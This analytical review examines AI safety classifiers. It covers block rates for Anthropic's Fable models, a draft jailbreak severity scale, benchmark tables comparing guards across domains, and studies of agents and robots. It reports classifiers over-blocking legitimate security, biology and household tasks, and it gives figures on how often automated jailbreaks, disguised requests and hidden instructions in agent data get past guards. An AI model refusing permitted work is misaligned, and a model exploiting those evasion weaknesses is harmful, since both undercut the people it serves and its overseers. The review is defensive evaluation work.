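The other complaint was that simple tasks such as analysing code triggered the classifiers, as the French technology site Developpez.com reported in *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*. Researchers in the article blamed keyword filters. Anthropic describes a more sophisticated system, and 10a Labs found that the classifiers detected the broader pattern of an attack as well as risky words. A trained classifier can still give certain words too much weight, though, so the researchers may be right that simple tasks trigger the classifiers even if keyword filters are not the cause.

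The security company CovertSwarm criticizes Anthropic's 5% figure in *Claude Fable 5*, pointing out that for people who do security work, "that 5% is the job". If security work made up 2% of sessions and the classifiers interrupted all of them, the overall rate could still be below 5%. A rate for each profession would be much more informative than the average.

When Fable's classifiers block a request in Anthropic's apps, the user still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, the strongest model most of these users had before June. They miss out on an improvement but lose little that they already had. Blocked defenders would still be at a disadvantage if criminals got hold of something better.

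Biologists had a similar complaint, but for a different reason. Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic decided this might no longer be enough for Fable, partly because the model could now do real research tasks. Without specific training, Fable predicted better than specialised models how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Someone designing a dangerous virus might use the same skill.

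Anthropic gives two examples of how hard it is to separate good and bad uses of biology. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. At launch, the company avoided the problem by blocking almost all biology. People asking about their lab results or symptoms, or studying for a biology class, could be switched to the weaker model.

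The August 2026 rewrite of the constitution was mainly meant to help these people, and it cut biology diversions by about 85%. Anthropic said Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Some AI researchers objected to the classifier for frontier AI development. Anthropic says it targets only a narrow set of tasks, such as building the systems that train very large models, because helping other developers could speed up AI progress without safety measures to match. One critic quoted by Fortune (2026) argued that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific and technological progress. The dispute is more about policy than detection, since even a classifier that applied Anthropic's rules perfectly would block the work these critics want to do.

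### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The Amazon report led to a three-week shutdown partly because nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak had to be before a government should act. Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

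Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

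They add up the scores and convert the total into a level. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many attack tasks rates CJS-4, and a simple database attack of the kind found in tutorials rates CJS-0.

Breadth is the axis most closely related to a guard's coverage. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero, and scores rise with the number of vulnerability types and attack stages a technique works on. This graded score is also more informative than the label "universal jailbreak". A technique that works on 60% of tasks is universal by Cunningham and colleagues' definition but not by FAR.AI's, while its breadth score is fairly high.

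If the capability gain score is zero, however, reviewers stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, no matter how broad it is. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have been severe, but the same behaviour today would rate CJS-0 because every vulnerability scanner already detects it.

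This makes sense for measuring immediate danger, but it could hide a weakness in a guard. The Amazon technique would presumably rate CJS-0 or close to it, since weaker models could produce everything in the report. A very broad technique could get an equally low first rating if someone demonstrated it only on easy tasks, even though it might also work on hard ones. Reviewers can never lower a rating, but they can raise it when the rules seem to understate the risk. They would first have to think of testing the technique on harder tasks to know there was a reason to raise it.

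### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 5, had narrower restrictions. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, reports that the model's cybersecurity guard triggered less often than Fable 5's and allowed everyday defensive work such as scanning source code for vulnerabilities. Biology questions didn't trigger a switch, because Anthropic considered the model less dangerous in that field. The guard also checks files, search results and anything else the model reads, so it can flag a harmless request because of a document the user didn't write.

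Claude Fable 5.1 was better at cybersecurity tasks than Fable 5, so Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for it. Anthropic still reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though the safeguards were more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Both a wider margin and fewer false positives are possible if the classifier gets better at separating harmless requests from harmful ones. Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity.

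Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2's safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's in early testing across three Anthropic products. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%.

These three figures also give a rough idea of how the earlier blocks were divided. If cybersecurity made up a share c of Fable 5.1's blocks and biology made up the rest, then:

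- 0.60 × c + 0.40 × (1 − c) = 0.55
- c = 0.75

About three quarters of the blocks would then have been for cybersecurity. The estimate is rough, because the percentages are rounded and the calculation leaves out the classifiers for distillation and AI development. Still, it suggests that cybersecurity blocks caused most of the inconvenience by then, which is plausible for a model that many people use for programming.

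Anthropic says the guards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1. The fall in blocks is not evidence of this, because the total depends almost entirely on harmless requests. Testing the claim would require running the same attacks against both versions, as Anthropic did with its automated attacker before the launch of Fable 5.

Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. It sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5. Organisations that need more access can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, which serve much the same purpose as OpenAI's vetted access. Business customers outside the cybersecurity programme can also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether the customer has fixed them.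 Because Claude Security is built for defensive work, Anthropic can offer the stronger model there without relying as heavily on a classifier to identify each user's intent.

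## Nineteen guards tested in eight domains

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each tested their guards on one or two domains, using their own questions and definitions of harm, so their results are hard to compare. Kang and colleagues ran 19 guards on the same test, Poly-Guard, which covers social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. These are general-purpose guards that anyone can download or rent, and their recall varies widely. Llama Guard 4, for example, caught 75.9% of the harmful items in cybersecurity, 29.0% in code generation and 3.8% of those based on the EU AI Act. This variation comes partly from gaps in coverage and partly from how the team wrote the items.

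### How the team built the test

Kang and colleagues started from existing rules instead of writing their own list of harms. A web-browsing AI agent collected more than 150 policy documents, including the content rules of social networks, the conduct codes of large employers, guidance from financial regulators and bar associations, and two European laws, the AI Act and the data protection law GDPR. Nearly all the sources are Western. Language models then did most of the remaining work:

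1. A model extracted each prohibition, split up compound rules and merged duplicates. This produced more than 1,000 rules in over 400 categories.
2. A model with little safety training wrote examples that break each rule, some blatantly and some subtly.
3. A model edited each harmful example as lightly as possible to give it a harmless purpose, such as education or defence.
4. The team turned the examples into statements, questions, instructions and conversations, for a total of more than 100,000 items.

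The harmless twins make the test demanding because each keeps the sensitive subject and most of the wording of its harmful counterpart. A guard that reacts mainly to alarming words will flag both. Recall on Poly-Guard therefore means little without the share of twins that the guard also flagged.

The method for generating requests also differed between domains. In finance and law, the team generated harmful and harmless requests separately, then reworded only the harmful ones so that they appeared to serve a good purpose. In cybersecurity, it asked a model for malicious instructions about known attack techniques and types of malware. This difference alone could make a guard do better in cybersecurity than in law, whatever its training data contained.

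### Recall by domain

The table gives recall in percent for six of the guards, all on their default settings. WildGuard comes from the Allen Institute for AI, Granite Guardian from IBM, Aegis Defensive from NVIDIA and Azure Content Safety from Microsoft. LLM Guard uses GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model.

| Domain | Llama Guard 4 | WildGuard | Granite Guardian 3B | Aegis Defensive | LLM Guard | Azure Content Safety |
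|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media (messaging and posting) | 54.8 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 78.1 | 12.7 |
| Human resources (service companies) | 23.7 | 72.3 | 89.1 | 74.4 | 60.7 | 2.6 |
| Finance | 60.6 | 77.1 | 86.0 | 60.9 | 75.6 | 0.0 |
| Law | 65.8 | 63.8 | 74.3 | 36.2 | 55.7 | 0.3 |
| Education | 23.1 | 65.2 | 84.4 | 55.1 | 51.7 | 1.8 |
| Code generation | 29.0 | 50.3 | 54.6 | 56.1 | 33.1 | 0.1 |
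| Cybersecurity | 75.9 | 86.2 | 90.0 | 80.8 | 90.2 | 1.8 |
| EU AI Act | 3.8 | 72.7 | 79.3 | 62.4 | 58.4 | 1.3 |
| GDPR | 3.4 | 90.2 | 87.8 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 0.3 |

Cybersecurity is among the best-covered domains. Kang and colleagues split some domains into parts, giving twelve results for each guard, and cybersecurity has the highest recall of the twelve for 14 of the 19 guards. Code generation is among the worst covered, with no guard's recall exceeding 56.1%. Even that is only slightly above the 52.0% reached by the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, the smallest version, which flags about half of everything whether it is harmful or not.

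Azure Content Safety catches almost nothing outside social media. This is probably more because its policy doesn't cover the other domains than because it misses content the policy does cover. For example, a filter for abusive content isn't designed to flag a request about insider trading. The default settings may also have been lenient. A company that used it as its only guard would have had practically no protection against cyberattacks.

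### Inside the cybersecurity and code scores

The study's appendix breaks cybersecurity down by type of request. Each cell gives recall, then the false-positive rate on the harmless twins, both in percent, for guards that read only the user's request.

| Guard | Malware | Exploiting vulnerabilities | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 63.1 / 0.6 | 74.9 / 29.7 | 77.3 / 10.1 |
| WildGuard | 79.8 / 11.1 | 74.4 / 34.7 | 97.1 / 45.8 |
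| Granite Guardian 3B | 83.1 / 18.9 | 91.5 / 70.4 | 97.0 / 73.6 |
| Aegis Defensive | 78.4 / 2.5 | 77.4 / 33.2 | 76.1 / 12.3 |
| LLM Guard | 83.5 / 10.0 | 83.9 / 49.3 | 97.0 / 48.0 |
| Azure Content Safety | 11.8 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Most of these guards have at least as high a recall on phishing as on malware, but their false positives suggest that they handle phishing less well. Aegis Defensive flags 78.4% of malware requests and only 2.5% of their harmless twins, so it separates the two well. Granite Guardian catches nearly all the phishing requests, but it also flags almost three quarters of the harmless ones.

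Exploiting vulnerabilities is the category closest to the dual-use work that Anthropic's and OpenAI's guards have difficulty with. All five guards that catch much of it also flag at least 29.7% of the twins. Poly-Guard's good cybersecurity results therefore apply mainly to openly malicious requests and are weak evidence that a guard could distinguish an attacker from a defender.

Some guards perform much better when they are given the model's answer as well as the prompt. When Granite Guardian was given whole conversations about exploiting vulnerabilities, its false-positive rate fell from 70.4% to 0.5% and its recall rose to 98.0%. Llama Guard 4 also improved on both measures. These results support the case for Anthropic's exchange classifier, although WildGuard still flagged 52.3% of the harmless conversations.

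For every guard, the figures for a further category, misuse of code interpreters, are identical to those for phishing, probably because someone copied them by mistake. The overall cybersecurity score is a plain average that includes the code-interpreter figures. Leaving them out would lower Llama Guard 4's recall from 75.9% to about 74.3%, so the duplication has little effect on the comparison between domains.

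The code generation domain covers requests for programs that discriminate against groups of people and for programs with security flaws. Requests for malware count under cybersecurity, so the code generation score doesn't include them. Aegis Defensive averaged 56.1% on code generation, catching 87.9% of the requests for biased code but only 19.6% of those for insecure code.

The insecure-code requests are a nearly impossible test for an input classifier. Kang and colleagues told the model that wrote them to avoid any word hinting at a flaw, so a typical request describes an ordinary function. Showing guards the flawed program itself did not reliably improve detection. Llama Guard 4's recall rose from 30.5% to 56.4%, but its false-positive rate rose from 4.9% to 28.3%, and Granite Guardian's recall fell from 43.3% to 21.8%. Finding a subtle flaw in a program is a job for a code-analysis tool,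 and it's not clear that a guard against misuse should do it at all.

### From Llama Guard 1 to Llama Guard 4

Comparing the several versions of Llama Guard that Meta has released can show whether coverage grows over time. The table shows recall in percent for four of them. For Llama Guard 3, it uses the 8-billion-parameter version.

| Domain | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 4 |
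|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media (messaging and posting) | 22.9 | 36.3 | 49.4 | 54.8 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.7 | 86.2 | 69.8 | 75.9 |
| Finance | 13.5 | 82.8 | 49.0 | 60.6 |
| Law | 6.4 | 86.6 | 49.2 | 65.8 |
| Education | 9.4 | 31.4 | 19.0 | 23.1 |
| Code generation | 19.3 | 36.0 | 7.5 | 29.0 |
| EU AI Act | 10.8 | 53.4 | 38.7 | 3.8 |
| GDPR | 9.8 | 60.2 | 24.5 | 3.4 |

Social media is the only domain where Llama Guard's recall improved with every release. Llama Guard 2 has the highest recall in every other domain, so the later versions would look worse there if recall were the only measure.

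In law, however, Llama Guard 2's 86.6% is misleading. The appendix gives false-positive rates for requests based on five of the legal sources, and Llama Guard 2 flagged between 87% and 100% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 4 also flagged more harmless than harmful requests in all five. The rewording may explain this result, since it gave only the harmful requests an encouraging tone and a worthy purpose.

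The decline on GDPR is more likely to be real. Llama Guard 2 caught 60.2% of the violations and flagged 18.2% of the twins, so it could tell them apart fairly well. Llama Guard 4 flagged only 3.4% of the violations and 0.4% of the twins, so it raised hardly any false alarms but missed nearly all the violations.

Kang and colleagues look more closely at Instagram, where the categories come from Meta's own rules. The average F1 score across 23 categories rose from 0.294 for Llama Guard 1 to 0.605 for Llama Guard 4. The score for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692, and the score for cybersecurity from 0.472 to 0.797. Hate speech, which the first version already handled well, fell from 0.769 to 0.734. Kang and colleagues warn that a guard can get worse at detecting familiar risks as it learns new ones. The hate speech figures only mildly support this, but developers should recheck the old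 categories after each retraining.

### Model size, conversations and missed harm

Kang and colleagues conclude that a larger guard isn't always better. Their main example is Llama Guard 3, whose 1-billion-parameter version has a higher average F1 score (0.485) than its 8-billion-parameter version (0.423).

This comparison is weak because a guard can raise its F1 score by flagging indiscriminately. Half of Poly-Guard's items are harmful, so a guard that flags items by coin toss has 50% precision and 50% recall, for an F1 score of 0.50. A guard that flags everything scores 0.67. The small Llama Guard 3 performs almost exactly like the coin toss. On GDPR, it flagged 52.9% of the violations and 53.6% of their harmless twins. The larger version flagged 24.5% of the violations and 2.6% of the twins, which makes it far more useful despite its lower F1 score.

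IBM's guards support the claim better. Granite Guardian 3B averages 0.774 and the 5B version 0.749, and both can distinguish violations from twins in most domains. But the gap is small, and the larger version raised fewer than half as many false alarms on GDPR (16.7% compared with 36.4%).

Guards also did better on conversations than on single requests. After excluding five very weak guards, the team found that 12 of the remaining 14 had higher F1 scores on conversations in code generation, and 13 did in cybersecurity. The team attributes this to the additional context in conversations.

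In law, by contrast, several guards did worse on conversations than on single requests. On items based on guidance from the National Center for State Courts, a US organisation, Granite Guardian 3B caught 77.4% of the harmful single requests but 1.5% of the conversations. LLM Guard's rate fell from 65.3% to 44.2%, while WildGuard's barely changed.

The law conversations may not all be harmful, which could account for part of the drop. The team got the answers from o4-mini, an OpenAI model with safety training, and discarded outright refusals. A cautious answer to a bad request could stay in the test and still count as a violation, so a guard that correctly judged it safe would be marked wrong. That wouldn't explain WildGuard's steady results, though, so some guards probably do have trouble with legal conversations.

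The team also reports that guards tend to be "conservative", meaning they raise fewer false alarms but miss more harm. On social media, average precision was 0.701 and average recall 0.479. Given 100 harmful and 100 harmless items, a guard with those scores would catch about 48 of the harmful ones and wrongly flag about 20 of the harmless ones. That false alarm rate is low only relative to the share of harm missed, and it would be intolerable in a chatbot, although the rate on ordinary traffic should be much lower than on twins chosen to be confusing.

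The tendency doesn't apply to every guard or subject. WildGuard flagged 90.2% of the GDPR violations, the highest recall of any guard, and 81.0% of the twins. The team used default settings, so a different threshold might correct some of these imbalances, but it can't help a guard that scores violations and twins similarly.

### Results under attack

Kang and colleagues also tested whether five of the stronger guards would keep flagging harmful items after an automated attack had altered them. They used only items that all five guards had caught in their original form. Across all domains, the altered items got past:

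- WildGuard 19.8% of the time
- LLM Guard 64.5%
- Aegis Defensive 67.7%
- MDJudge 2, from OpenSafetyLab, 77.6%
- Granite Guardian 5B 92.8%

Good recall on plain requests doesn't guarantee robustness. Granite Guardian 5B caught 89.5% of cybersecurity items in the main test, but 91.2% of the altered ones got past it. WildGuard often flags harmless text, which may protect it in the same way as Claude Fable 5's safety margin. Over-flagging can't be the whole explanation, though, because Granite Guardian 5B also flags many harmless phishing requests and still missed most of the altered items.

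The paper also reports that guards held up better on the most serious risks. WildGuard let through almost none of the altered items about practices that the EU AI Act bans outright, such as subliminal manipulation. But the appendix shows that it also flagged about 92% of the harmless twins in those eight categories, so its result is weak evidence that guards do better on more serious risks.

### Guards applying someone else's rules

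The EU AI Act results show most clearly why Poly-Guard recall shouldn't be treated as a measure of ability. Only four of the 19 guards flagged violations more often than harmless twins. Fourteen flagged the twins more often, and one flagged almost nothing. Granite Guardian 3B had the best recall, but it also flagged 56.0% of the twins. The guards may have been unable to tell the difference, or the machine-written twins may not always have been clearly harmless. The Act concerns what an AI system does and who uses it, so changing a few words may not be enough to make a project lawful.

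The tests may also be unfair to these guards, whose makers designed them around other rules. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that each version of Llama Guard follows a fixed list of harms, at first six categories from Meta and later 13 from the industry group MLCommons. Some of the low recall may therefore come from differences between the tests' rules and the guards' own, rather than from failure at their intended job.

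Developers have since built guards that read the operator's policy along with the text, but these guards don't always follow the policy. *LPG* (2026) tested models on items that broke a rule, then deleted that rule from the policy, so the correct verdict changed to "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was built for this kind of task, did so in only 36%. It seems to rely partly on an idea of harm that it learned in training.

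Long policies are another problem. In *SafePyramid* (2026), the average score of gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, OpenAI's open policy-reading guard, rose from 23.6% to 52.4% when it checked one rule at a time instead of the whole policy. An operator with 50 rules would need 50 checks for each message, which weakens the argument that guards are cheap to run. Guards also did worst on policies organised in unfamiliar ways. Giving all 19 guards Poly-Guard's rules might therefore have improved their scores without closing the gaps.

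### Newer guards

All the guards in Poly-Guard date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the percentages describe an older generation of guards. Qwen3Guard has since become a common point of comparison for general chat safety. *UniGuard* (October 2026) compares its own small guard with Qwen3Guard, DynaGuard, PolicyGuard and AgentDoG, a guard for sequences of AI agents' actions. PolicyGuard comes from *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), which uses 59,997 pairs of written policies and records of agents' actions to test whether the actions break the policy.

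Recent studies still include guards from the older families. *UniGuard* includes Llama Guard 3, and *PolicyShiftGuard*, a July 2026 study of guards for images, includes Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 2. Kang and colleagues' results don't cover the newer guards, so they don't show whether those guards have the same gaps.

### Guards for agents that use tools

An AI agent can take actions, such as sending an email or moving money, that are harmful even if their wording is innocent. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, used the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 to check an agent's actions before the agent carried them out. The first test used 60 labelled actions in areas such as payments, private data and destructive commands. The guard flagged 85% of the violations and wrongly flagged 9% of the permitted actions.

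The second test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Llama Guard 3 flagged 54% of 35 hostile instructions and 10% of 97 ordinary user requests. Because the false-alarm rates are similar, a difference in strictness is unlikely to explain the drop in recall. With only 35 hostile instructions, though, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 70%.

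Ray attributes the drop to the guard's training on harmful content, which carries over only partly to judging what an agent has permission to do. An instruction to forward a file is fine from the user but dangerous from a stranger's email. The test gave the guard only the text of each instruction, without the conversation or any sign of the instruction's source. The guard might have done better with that context, but a list of forbidden subjects would still be the wrong policy for judging permission.

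### Guards for robots

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) studies the same problem in a simulated home. The team attached six guards to a robot controlled by a language model. They gave the robot 300 dangerous instructions, altered by five known types of jailbreak, and 300 safe chores, and recorded whether the guard stepped in and whether the simulated harm happened.

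With GPT-4o controlling the robot and no guard, 47.7% of the attacks ended in harm. Llama Guard 3 Vision, a version that can also read images, let 40.0% of attacks through when it checked only the text of the instruction. Fewer attacks, 20.1%, ended in harm, because the robot sometimes fails to carry out a dangerous instruction that gets past the guard. The guard also blocked 2.7% of the safe chores.

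Showing the guard what the robot could see raised the share of attacks it let through to 54.5%. The images were meant to help it notice dangers such as a candle near something flammable. For EMBGuard, a guard designed specifically for robots, the share rose from 33.1% to 64.1%. The team suggests that a picture full of ordinary household objects dilutes the warning signs in the text. Images also reduced false alarms, so part of the effect resembles a higher threshold for flagging an attack.

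RoboSafe, which checks each movement just before the robot makes it, had the best safety results by a wide margin. It let through 7.2% of attacks, and 5.8% ended in harm. The researchers credit the timing of its checks and its access to the state of the simulated home. But RoboSafe hardly distinguished between attacks and ordinary chores, intervening in about 93% of attacks and blocking 91.0% of safe chores. The robot completed 11.3% of the safe chores, compared with 64.8% without a guard.

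## Guards for finance, medicine and law

The guards that Kang and colleagues tested missed many harmful requests in finance and law. Their policies may not have covered those harms, or the guards may have failed to interpret the specialist terms. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied the second possibility by training a guard on financial, medical and legal vocabulary and comparing it with general-purpose guards.

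Their example is the word "haircut". In finance, a haircut is a cut in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so a lender might count a $100 bond as only $90 of security for a loan. Someone who asks how to hide large haircuts in a valuation wants to make assets look safer than they are. A guard that knows only the everyday meaning of the word could easily miss this.

### From Wikipedia terms to a trained guard

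The researchers, from the South Korean university KAIST and the online bank KakaoBank, first collected about 766,000 page titles from Wikipedia's finance, healthcare and law categories. Software removed the names of people, organisations and places, and GPT-4o picked out terms that could be relevant to a harmful request. Three people then voted on these terms and kept 2,646: 989 in finance, 1,012 in healthcare and 645 in law.

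GPT-4o wrote prompts around each term, using Wikipedia text as background. Some prompts are requests for help with something harmful. Others are ordinary professional questions, included so that the guard doesn't learn to treat the terms themselves as signs of danger. Mistral 7B wrote cooperative answers to the prompts, and Gemma 3 wrote refusals.

Three more models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max) then sorted each item into one of 13 categories of harm or marked it harmless. The team kept an item only if at least two of the three assigned it the same category, discarding items that all three marked as harmful but put in three different categories.

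After removing near-duplicates, the team had 22,182 specialised items. It set aside 2,275 for testing and combined the other 19,907 with 36,746 general examples from public safety datasets and real chatbot conversations. It then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model, on these 56,653 items, which took about three hours on four graphics processors.

### Scores in the three fields

Each cell gives the F1 score for prompts, then the F1 score for answers, both out of 100, on the specialised test set.

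| Guard | Finance | Medicine | Law | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 94.1 / 96.7 | 91.2 / 86.2 | 94.6 / 92.4 | 93.3 / 92.7 |
| WildGuard | 84.8 / 82.4 | 81.0 / 62.8 | 88.0 / 83.1 | 84.4 / 77.4 |
| Aegis Defensive | 84.8 / 91.8 | 77.7 / 78.0 | 85.7 / 88.1 | 82.9 / 87.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 74.3 / 87.6 | 69.1 / 81.9 | 67.5 / 80.4 | 71.1 / 84.2 |
| Azure Content Safety | 6.0 / 0.6 | 21.7 / 4.9 | 18.7 / 3.8 | 14.1 / 2.6 |
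| OpenAI Moderation | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 2.0 | 0.7 / 0.0 | 0.5 / 0.6 |
| Perspective API | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 2.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.6 |

ExpGuard has the highest score in every column. Choi and colleagues emphasise its 15.3-point lead over WildGuard on answers, but it leads Aegis Defensive there by only 5.5 points. WildGuard scored low on medical answers entirely because it missed 54.3% of the harmful ones, as it flagged none of the harmless ones.

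The commercial filters' near-zero scores are weak evidence that vocabulary is the problem, because these filters mainly target abusive content, while about 97% of the harmful finance items in the dataset concern fraud or planning other crimes.

Specialised training doesn't seem to have made ExpGuard worse at general safety. On eight public test sets, it averaged 85.7 on prompts and 78.5 on answers, compared with 84.2 and 78.8 for WildGuard.

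### What the specialised data contributed

To find out which training data mattered, the team retrained ExpGuard three times, leaving out a different part of the data each time. The table shows F1 scores on the specialised test set.

| Training data | Prompts | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| Without the specialised items | 85.3 | 92.0 |
| Without the human-written general examples | 93.4 | 92.3 |
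| Without the real chatbot conversations | 93.2 | 92.3 |

When trained without the specialised items, ExpGuard was only 0.9 points ahead of WildGuard on prompts, so those items account for nearly all of its lead. Removing the human-written general examples, which were a larger part of the training set, made almost no difference to the prompt score, so the drop isn't just the effect of having less data. Model size also seems to matter less than coverage here, since a 1.5-billion-parameter version of ExpGuard scored 89.6 on prompts, well above the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard.

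Removing the specialised items lowered the answer score by only 0.7 points. This could easily be due to chance, because the answer score varied between 91.4 and 93.3 when the team repeated the full training from different random starting points. The prompt score was 93.3 every time, so its 8-point drop is much more convincing.

Professional vocabulary probably matters less for output classifiers than for input classifiers, because an answer spells out what the request leaves implicit. A request about valuation haircuts may be one line long, but a useful answer has to explain how to mislead the people who rely on the valuation, and much of that explanation will be in ordinary words.

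This can't be the whole explanation, though. Even without the specialised items, ExpGuard beat WildGuard by 14.6 points on answers, and both classified the same answers. ExpGuard may have had an advantage because Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 also wrote answers for its general training data, and the same three models labelled them. It could therefore learn how these models refuse, and what the labellers tend to count as harmful, without any specialised examples.

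Another experiment supports this explanation. The team used a larger Mistral model instead of Mistral 7B to write the cooperative answers. ExpGuard's answer score on the specialised test rose from 92.7 to 94.5, a bigger change than removing all the specialised data had made, but its average on answers in the public tests fell from 78.5 to 74.3. Choi and colleagues think the smaller model's style is closer to that of the answers in the public tests.

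### How much of the lead comes from the threshold

The default thresholds also favour ExpGuard on answers, where it catches more harmful content partly because it is stricter. Averaged over the three fields, ExpGuard missed 10.5% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 6.8% of harmless ones, while WildGuard missed 37.1% but wrongly flagged only 1.1%.

When the team set ExpGuard and WildGuard to flag 1% of harmless answers, each caught 64.2% of the harmful ones. On medical answers, WildGuard caught slightly more, 47.7% compared with 42.7%. At a limit of 5% of harmless answers flagged, ExpGuard caught 86.6% of harmful answers overall and WildGuard caught 82.0%. ExpGuard's advantage on answers therefore depends heavily on how many false alarms an operator will accept.

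ExpGuard's advantage on prompts is much better supported. When each guard flagged 1% of harmless prompts, ExpGuard caught 86.2% of harmful ones and WildGuard caught 67.0%. This fits the ablation, in which the specialised data clearly improved the prompt score but not the answer score.

### Guards that react to the disguise

Choi and colleagues also disguised some of the professional requests with four published jailbreak methods. Some guards, including Llama Guard 3, flagged certain disguised versions more often than the plain ones, although disguising a request should make it harder to detect.

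The team's explanation is that these guards don't identify what makes the plain request harmful, but do detect the odd structure that a jailbreak method leaves behind. A guard like this could do well in a jailbreak test and still miss a professional who asks for help with fraud in the usual terms of the trade.

The team didn't test this explanation directly. One test would be to disguise harmless questions with the same methods. If the guards flagged those too, that would show they were reacting to the disguise.

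Guards that check legal rules have a similar weakness. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that keeps personal data for 400 days when the rule allows 90. A guard correctly flags the case, but it still flags it after the researchers replace the rule with an unrelated one or delete it, so its verdict depends on how the situation sounds and not on the rule.

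This is unsurprising for guards such as Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, because they never receive the rule. Latent Policy Guard receives the rule and identifies the relevant clause more than 90% of the time, but its verdict hardly changed when Sadhu and colleagues replaced that clause with one that permits the conduct. Step-by-step reasoning avoided the problem, but it takes more computation than a quick verdict.

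### Limits of the ExpGuard test

ExpGuard's training and test items came from the same process, in which the same model wrote the prompts and the same three models labelled them. There are about eight specialised items for every term, and the paper doesn't say whether the training and test sets used different terms. If not, most of the test vocabulary probably appeared in the training data. ExpGuard's score of 93.3 on prompts therefore measures how well it handles items similar to those it was trained on, and real requests from bankers, doctors or lawyers could be much harder.

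The labels are also less reliable than "expert-annotated" implies. Experts checked only the finance items, which make up 42% of the test set. These experts were bank employees who co-wrote the paper, and they could see the models' verdict while choosing their own. They agreed with the models at 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but seeing the verdict may have raised their agreement.

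That agreement may not carry over to medicine. The bank experts marked a request as unsafe only if it clearly sought something illegal. But about 27% of the harmful healthcare items in the full dataset are in the category "unqualified professional advice", which often involves nothing illegal. All three models chose the same category for 76% of the finance items they labelled, 69% of the law items and only 50% of the healthcare items.

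Some of the individual labels are debatable:

- Two of the three models classed a question about how to perform a standard wrist test for carpal tunnel syndrome as a harmful request for professional advice.
- Two models classed a request about profiting from price delays between currency markets as fraud. Two of the three then judged an answer explaining the strategy to be harmless.
- The dataset treats a question about arbitrage betting as harmful, although the paper acknowledges that the practice isn't always illegal.

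A guard that lets such items through may simply have a narrower definition of harm. This could be one reason most guards, including ExpGuard, had their lowest scores in medicine.

### Other tests in finance

Two finance studies avoid some of these problems. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a team mostly from the financial data company Bloomberg tested open guards on its own red-teaming data. The guards missed most of the risks the team had identified.

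Much of this is a policy gap. Under a widely used general safety standard from MLCommons, a chatbot may give financial advice if it includes a disclaimer. Gehrmann and colleagues point out that this may not be enough for an investment firm, which has legal duties about what it recommends and how it describes its services.

Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FinGuard*, used 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents to build a test of 1,020 requests with answers. Three financial experts labelled every item independently, then discussed their disagreements and discarded 30 items they couldn't agree on. The team also trained its own guard, FinGuard. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, and its first row shows a hypothetical guard that flags everything.

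| Guard | Requests | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 84.4 | 47.2 |
| FinGuard | 90.2 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.1, given FinGuard's list of violations | 74.3 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict mode | 35.5 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose mode | 11.2 | 19.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 23.9 | 28.9 |

The first row's score for requests is high because 73% of them break a rule, so FinGuard's 90.2 on requests is less impressive than it looks. Its 85.4 on answers is a much stronger result because only 31% of them break a rule.

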